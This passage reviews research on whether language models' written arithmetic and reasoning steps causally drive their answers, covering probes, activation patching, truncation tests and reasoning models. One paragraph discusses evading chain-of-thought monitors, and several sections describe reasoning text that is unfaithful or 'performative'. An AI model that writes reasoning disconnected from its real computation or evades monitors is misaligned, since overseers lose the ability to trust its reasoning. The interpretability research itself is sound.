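Carries were modestly readable before the model wrote anything and almost unreadable midway through the working. The two checkpoints barely differed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a related study of an older model in the same family, also found little change after SFT. Its probes for information given in the prompt improved from 78.7% to 95.3% accuracy at the SFT stage, then levelled off through DPO and reinforcement learning.

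Merin showed that a quantity may be readable without affecting the output. Dalton tried three times to change the carry inside the network and have the answer change to match.

**Steering along the probe's direction.** A linear probe defines a direction $u$ in the network's internal state, and activations for sums with and without a carry have different average positions along it, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. For a state $h$ from a sum whose carry is $c$, Dalton moved it to the average position for the opposite carry:

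$$h' = h + (\mu_{1-c} - h^\top u)\,u.$$

This had essentially no effect on the log-odds of the counterfactual answer, shifting them, relative to equally large moves in random directions, by 0.004 nats in the SFT checkpoint and −0.002 nats in the final one.

Carry information might be spread over many dimensions, so Dalton used 1,024 pairs of sums to train a method that searches for the part of the model's state that holds it. This test did use literal column-and-carry working, with lines of the form "Tens: 6 + 3 + carry 1 = 10; write 0 and carry 1." Swapping the chosen part between two sums with opposite carries should change the answer to the counterfactual one. The swap produced that answer in 1.6% of 64 new cases for the SFT checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one, even though the swapped part covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions.

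Dalton used activation patching to replace the model's internal values at the eight tokens just before a column's calculation with those from a sum with the opposite carry. In 64 controlled cases, the model never gave the counterfactual answer. In 15 pairs of sums with the model's own working, the patch raised the odds of the counterfactual digit by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 but had a smaller effect on the complete answer.

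### What these failures can and can't show

The three failures are evidence against the idea that the model stores the carry in one place and reads it from there to write the next digit. But the model could still use a carry that is spread over more positions and layers than any test covered, or stored in a form that a linear method can't isolate.

The written text may also explain part of the failure. In the template, "carry 1" was still written on a line above the changed position, and the digits were still in the question. At a later position, the model could get the carry from either of them, whatever Dalton had done to one internal copy. The failure would fit a model that depends heavily on its written carries, but it would fit equally well if the tool had missed the carry.

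The layer where the patch was applied also matters. Dalton tried every layer on 16 sums and chose layers 27 and 28 of 32. Those may be too late in the network, as Kang and colleagues' late-layer replacements probably were.

Dalton doesn't describe a check, like Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's, of the largest effect the method could produce, so we don't know how large an effect these tools would show if the carry were in the places tested. Interventions by Baeumel and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues did shift answer digits by one, but their models had no written carries to use.

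The network may add the two digits first and include the carry later. Just before the model writes the result of "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", a technique that translates the internal state at a middle-to-late layer into likely words gives 14 a higher probability than 15 in every checkpoint. This is a single example, and the translation was fitted to the model as it was before post-training, so it may be unreliable here.

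### Subtraction

Dalton repeated the scoring of statements on 47 four-digit subtractions, where borrows take the place of carries. Scores were again higher overall for the DPO and final checkpoints than for the SFT checkpoint, but statements about borrows didn't stand out as clearly as statements about carries had. As a group, headings such as "Step 3: Subtract the tens place" scored highest.

Dalton concludes that models depend on such statements more for some tasks than for others. The evidence for that is thin, because only 10 of the 2,783 statements use an earlier borrow by reducing a digit, compared with 195 that use a carry in addition. Another 327 only mention borrowing, including lines such as "No borrowing needed here".

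### Does this hold for other models?

Dalton's paper studies one model family at one size, and nearly all its results come from sums on which the model finished its working, which excludes many of the longest responses. The probe analysis included only 16 of 64 six-digit test sums for the final checkpoint, but all 64 for the SFT checkpoint. Unfinished working may contain the most repetition and checking, so the model could treat its carries differently there.

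Results from other models suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably strengthen the link between a model's working and its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for correct answers. They cut the working at every token and measured how far the probability of the final answer was from its value after the full working. This measure fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the measure ended low and the working was too vague for another model to recover the answer, a model trained to answer directly learned about as well.

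A little supervised training before reinforcement learning changed this. On eight tasks where the measure had been close to zero, training on 64 worked examples from a stronger model raised it to about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without them. Olmo 3 had far more supervised training than that, which may be one reason its written working still affects its answers.

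The model didn't need any working for Dalton's easy sums, but half-finished steps made its answers so much worse that Yu and colleagues' measure would probably be high for these sums too.

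## Is the answer settled before the written work is finished?

When Dalton cut off Olmo 3's working two thirds of the way through, the model mostly gave wrong answers, even on sums it could do from the question alone. Other researchers interrupt models to find out when the answer settles. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence of reasoning as after ten, the last nine probably didn't affect it. When the answer settles depends on the problem's difficulty and the model's size, and it is easy to misjudge because the interruption itself can cause wrong answers.

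### Early answers and added mistakes

The early-answering test in its usual form dates from 2023. Lanham and colleagues had their 175-billion-parameter model write 100 pieces of reasoning for each multiple-choice question, averaging four sentences each. They asked the model for an answer with no reasoning, then again after each sentence of each piece. They measured how often these answers matched the one the model gave after its complete reasoning, whether or not either was right.

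Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of matching answers against the share of reasoning kept and reported the area above the curve. This area is 0 if the answer never changes, and it is larger the later the answer settles. It was 0.44 for algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy science questions.

A version of the model without chat training rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include an error. The chat model then continued the reasoning from there and answered. The areas were 0.52 and 0.07. The two tests ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order.

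Multiple choice makes the second test less reliable. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. After the added mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. It had plainly used the false number. But 7.2% was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was, and if the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have counted it as ignoring its reasoning.

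### Sums of 2 to 16 numbers

Lanham and colleagues also tested addition, where the model writes its own answer and the experimenter controls the difficulty. The problems had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. The model did not work in columns. For 264 + 964, it split 964 into 900 and 64 and added the parts, and it added eight numbers in pairs.

They ran these sums on a family of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, leaving out the two smallest, which did not reliably reply with a number. They measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without written working, which is the early-answering test with all the reasoning removed. The two answers matched more often for larger models on every kind of sum, and more often on easier sums for a model of a given size.

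Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with 2,000 problems of each kind. They expected the working to matter most at a larger model size for three-digit numbers than for two-digit ones. It mattered most at 13 billion parameters for both, although three sizes may be too few to show a shift.

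They also doubt the measure. On the multiple-choice tasks, they corrected it for models' tendency to pick the same letter regardless of the order of the options. The corrected score correlated closely with accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.74).

In addition, the link to accuracy is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let $q$ be the model's question-only accuracy and $w$ its accuracy with working. Two correct answers always match, so

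$$P(\text{same answer}) \ge q + w - 1.$$

With $q$ at 95% and $w$ at 98%, at least 93% of answers match, whatever the model did with its working. Two wrong sums rarely match unless the model makes the same mistake twice, so the match rate can't be much higher than $q$. For sums, the measure is therefore close to question-only accuracy. It indicates whether the model could do without its working, but not whether it used the working when it had it. Olmo 3 could do its sums unaided, yet when its own written steps contained a wrong total, it usually repeated that total.

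### Why size and difficulty work in opposite directions

A larger network usually has more layers, so it can perform more steps that depend on each other in one pass. It can therefore solve some problems without written work when a smaller network would need it. Harder problems require more of these steps and can exceed the larger network's limit too.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this limit directly in *Ceiling of a Task*. They gave networks a sequence of rotations of a solid object with 60 possible orientations and trained them to give the final orientation without written steps. The order of the rotations matters, so a network must in effect apply them one after another. Networks with two layers kept track for about the first 8 rotations, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. For a sequence of 20 rotations, the two-layer network would therefore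 need written steps, but the four-layer network would not.

A four-layer network that wrote down the orientation after each rotation was always right on sequences of up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

He and colleagues use this to define when a model needs its written working. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed number of passes could reach, and prove that no transformer can beat it once its working is replaced by text that doesn't depend on what it wrote. For the rotation task, the ceiling is the accuracy of guessing. A model that does better must be using the content of its written steps, although the proof doesn't require those steps to make sense to a human reader.

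A model could in principle add with 100% accuracy without written work, because a circuit of fixed depth can find all the carries in parallel. It needs written columns only if training has not taught it that method, which can easily happen. On a related sequence task where 100% accuracy is also possible without written work, the networks that did no written work reached only 25% at the longest length, because training did not find the solution.

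The same researchers also erased the working of reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy without working ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model. Every model lost between 52 and 60 percentage points, with no clear trend by size. Larger models solved more problems without working, but working also let them solve more problems that smaller models couldn't solve at all. On AIME 2024, a harder set, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 82 points.

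Whether the answer is settled before the written work is finished matters to people who read models' reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Monitors are harder to evade when a model needs its written reasoning, according to *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025). If a model can't reach its answer without writing, the reader at least sees something the answer depended on. Three-digit addition doesn't give that assurance, because a model may be able to find the sum without writing.

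### Which partial results exist before the working starts?

Truncation shows what a model answers when interrupted, but not what it has computed internally. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for partial results inside models as they solved chains of single-digit sums. A typical problem is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The model copies out the equations, writes B = 5, substitutes it to get A = 1 + 5, and ends with A = 6.

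They trained a separate probe for each variable, layer and position in the text on 10,000 problems, then tested each probe on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the training problems. The table gives the highest accuracy any probe reached on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Problem | Value | Steps needed | Before the working | During the working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
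| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Before the model began its working, the probes could reliably read only numbers stated in the question. They could read values one step away about a third to half of the time, and values further away much less often. Each value became clearly readable only shortly before the model wrote it. If a problem included an equation that the answer didn't need, the result of that equation never became reliably readable.

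Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the two-step problem. In the Qwen2.5 family, the probe read B before the working 50.5% of the time at 7 and 14 billion parameters and 67.4% of the time at 32 billion, but it read the final answer about 18% of the time at all three sizes.

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching on the two-step problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing values in the working changed the final answer, while replacing them in the question had little effect. The written "B = 5" depended on the "B = 2 + 3" just before it in the working, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. In model families other than Qwen, the question also had a weak influence on B.

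They conclude that the working faithfully reflects how the model computes its answer. The patching result is good evidence that the model uses nearby text, but the format of the working makes this likely, because it copies out every equation the model needs. After writing "B = 2 + 3", a model can compute B without going back to the question. Column working for 167 + 338 similarly restates 7 and 8 before adding them, so patching might show the same local pattern there even in a model that could add the two numbers without written working.

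The model may have been able to answer before the working, even though the probe readings at that point were low. When Merin made Qwen2.5-7B answer similar two-step problems directly, it got 69% right. On a two-step problem with the equations in the same order as Merin's, Kudo and colleagues' probe could read the answer before the working only 21.6% of the time. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Merin's patching suggests that the model combines the original digits late in the network, when it is about to write the answer. If the prompt leads it to write out working first, it may not do that calculation until later, which could explain the gap.

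### Reasoning models on easy and hard questions

Reasoning models write far longer working, and on easy questions they may write much of it after the answer has settled. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall of facts, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that need several steps.

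One study tried to predict the model's final answer at points throughout its reasoning in three ways: using a probe, forcing the model to answer immediately, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far. On MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the text went on. A difference near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it formed inside the network. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so its text lagged behind its internal answer even on GPQA's hard questions.

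How early the probe became accurate also depended on model size. On MMLU, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate early on. For versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy stayed level until late in the reasoning, then rose. For the 1.5-billion version, it was near chance until the second half of the reasoning. The smaller models apparently had to work out answers that the largest could recall.

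None of these questions is a sum, but with an easy addition, as with an MMLU question, the model may have the answer before it starts writing. Word problems were harder for the small models Garcia tested. After one step, those models could give hardly any of the answers they eventually got right.

### A jump at a single sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which the answer settles. They cut the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B after every sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in whatever it then answered. The boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

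$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

The rise was usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across competition maths, logic puzzles and science questions, the boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma's. Scalena and colleagues conclude that where the boundary falls depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

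This seems to contradict the difference that *Reasoning Theater* reports between easy and hard questions. But the analysis left out every problem that the model answered correctly without reasoning, which would usually include three-digit additions. Those are the problems on which an answer is most likely to be settled at the start.

They tested whether the later text mattered using GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME 2025, another set of hard competition problems. They changed some of the numbers in that reasoning by 1 to 5 and asked for the answer again.

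| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, errors up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The researchers call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. The last column doesn't fully support that, since altering half of the numbers in that text still changed 28% of the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers deleted the rest of the text for errors up to the boundary, but for errors after it, the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to the answer.

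The answer may often be settled at the point where the model first writes it down. When He and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024, its accuracy closely followed the share of problems in which the remaining text already stated the answer.

| Reasoning kept | Accuracy | Answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

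A jump in confidence at the boundary would be consistent with a model that has worked out the answer in writing and can now copy it. In that case, the steps before the boundary would produce the answer, and the later steps would mostly check it.

### An early probe reading is not an answer

Even if a probe predicts the final answer early, the model might not have given that answer at that point. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on many questions labelled with the model's eventual choice. Each probe also drew on many positions in the text, so it could combine information that the model had not yet combined.

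In Boppana and colleagues' smaller models, the probes got better at predicting the answer as the reasoning went on, but the models' forced answers did not improve at the same rate. The answer may have been in the network in a form the model couldn't yet use, or the probe may have been inferring it. Boppana and colleagues also suggest that the forced-answer prompt may have disrupted the model because it was text the model would not have produced itself.

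Changing a model's internal values is a stronger test than reading them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing from these values the direction that corresponds to the answer changed whether the model was right in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, and in up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a logic task. The direction therefore has some influence. But these are the largest effects found, and removing the direction late in the network may only stop the model from writing the answer, regardless of when the model worked it out.

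### Interrupting a model can cause the failure

A wrong answer after truncation is similarly ambiguous. The model may still have needed the missing steps, or the interruption may have disrupted it, as probably happened with Olmo 3. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the closing words they add are an intervention, because these words push the model to answer when it might have kept deliberating.

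Letting the model reply freely causes a different problem. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, when cut off early, continued reasoning in the answer part of its reply. GPT-OSS-20B gave only an answer when told to. If researchers don't check for this, the DeepSeek model will seem to have settled its answer early when it has only continued its reasoning in the answer.

Written work is sometimes cut off by accident. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 added binary numbers with medium reasoning effort, and 3% to 25% of its responses, depending on the input format, ran out of tokens before finishing. The researchers counted these unfinished responses as wrong. Excluding them would have raised normalised accuracy by as much as 0.58 at intermediate sizes.

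Column working adds its own complication because it shortens the problem as it goes. After seven columns of a ten-digit addition, the text contains the last seven digits of the sum and the carry into the eighth column. Many models can do the remaining three-digit addition, with its known carry, unaided. If interrupting the model did no harm, such a model would settle on the answer after 70% of the columns. On a four-digit sum it would settle after 25%, and on a three-digit sum before it wrote anything. An early-answering test would count the last three columns as unnecessary in every case, but the model would still have needed the first seven on the ten-digit sum.

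Such a test is harder than it looks because of the order of the digits. A model stopped after seven of ten columns must write the three digits its working has not reached before it can copy the seven it has.
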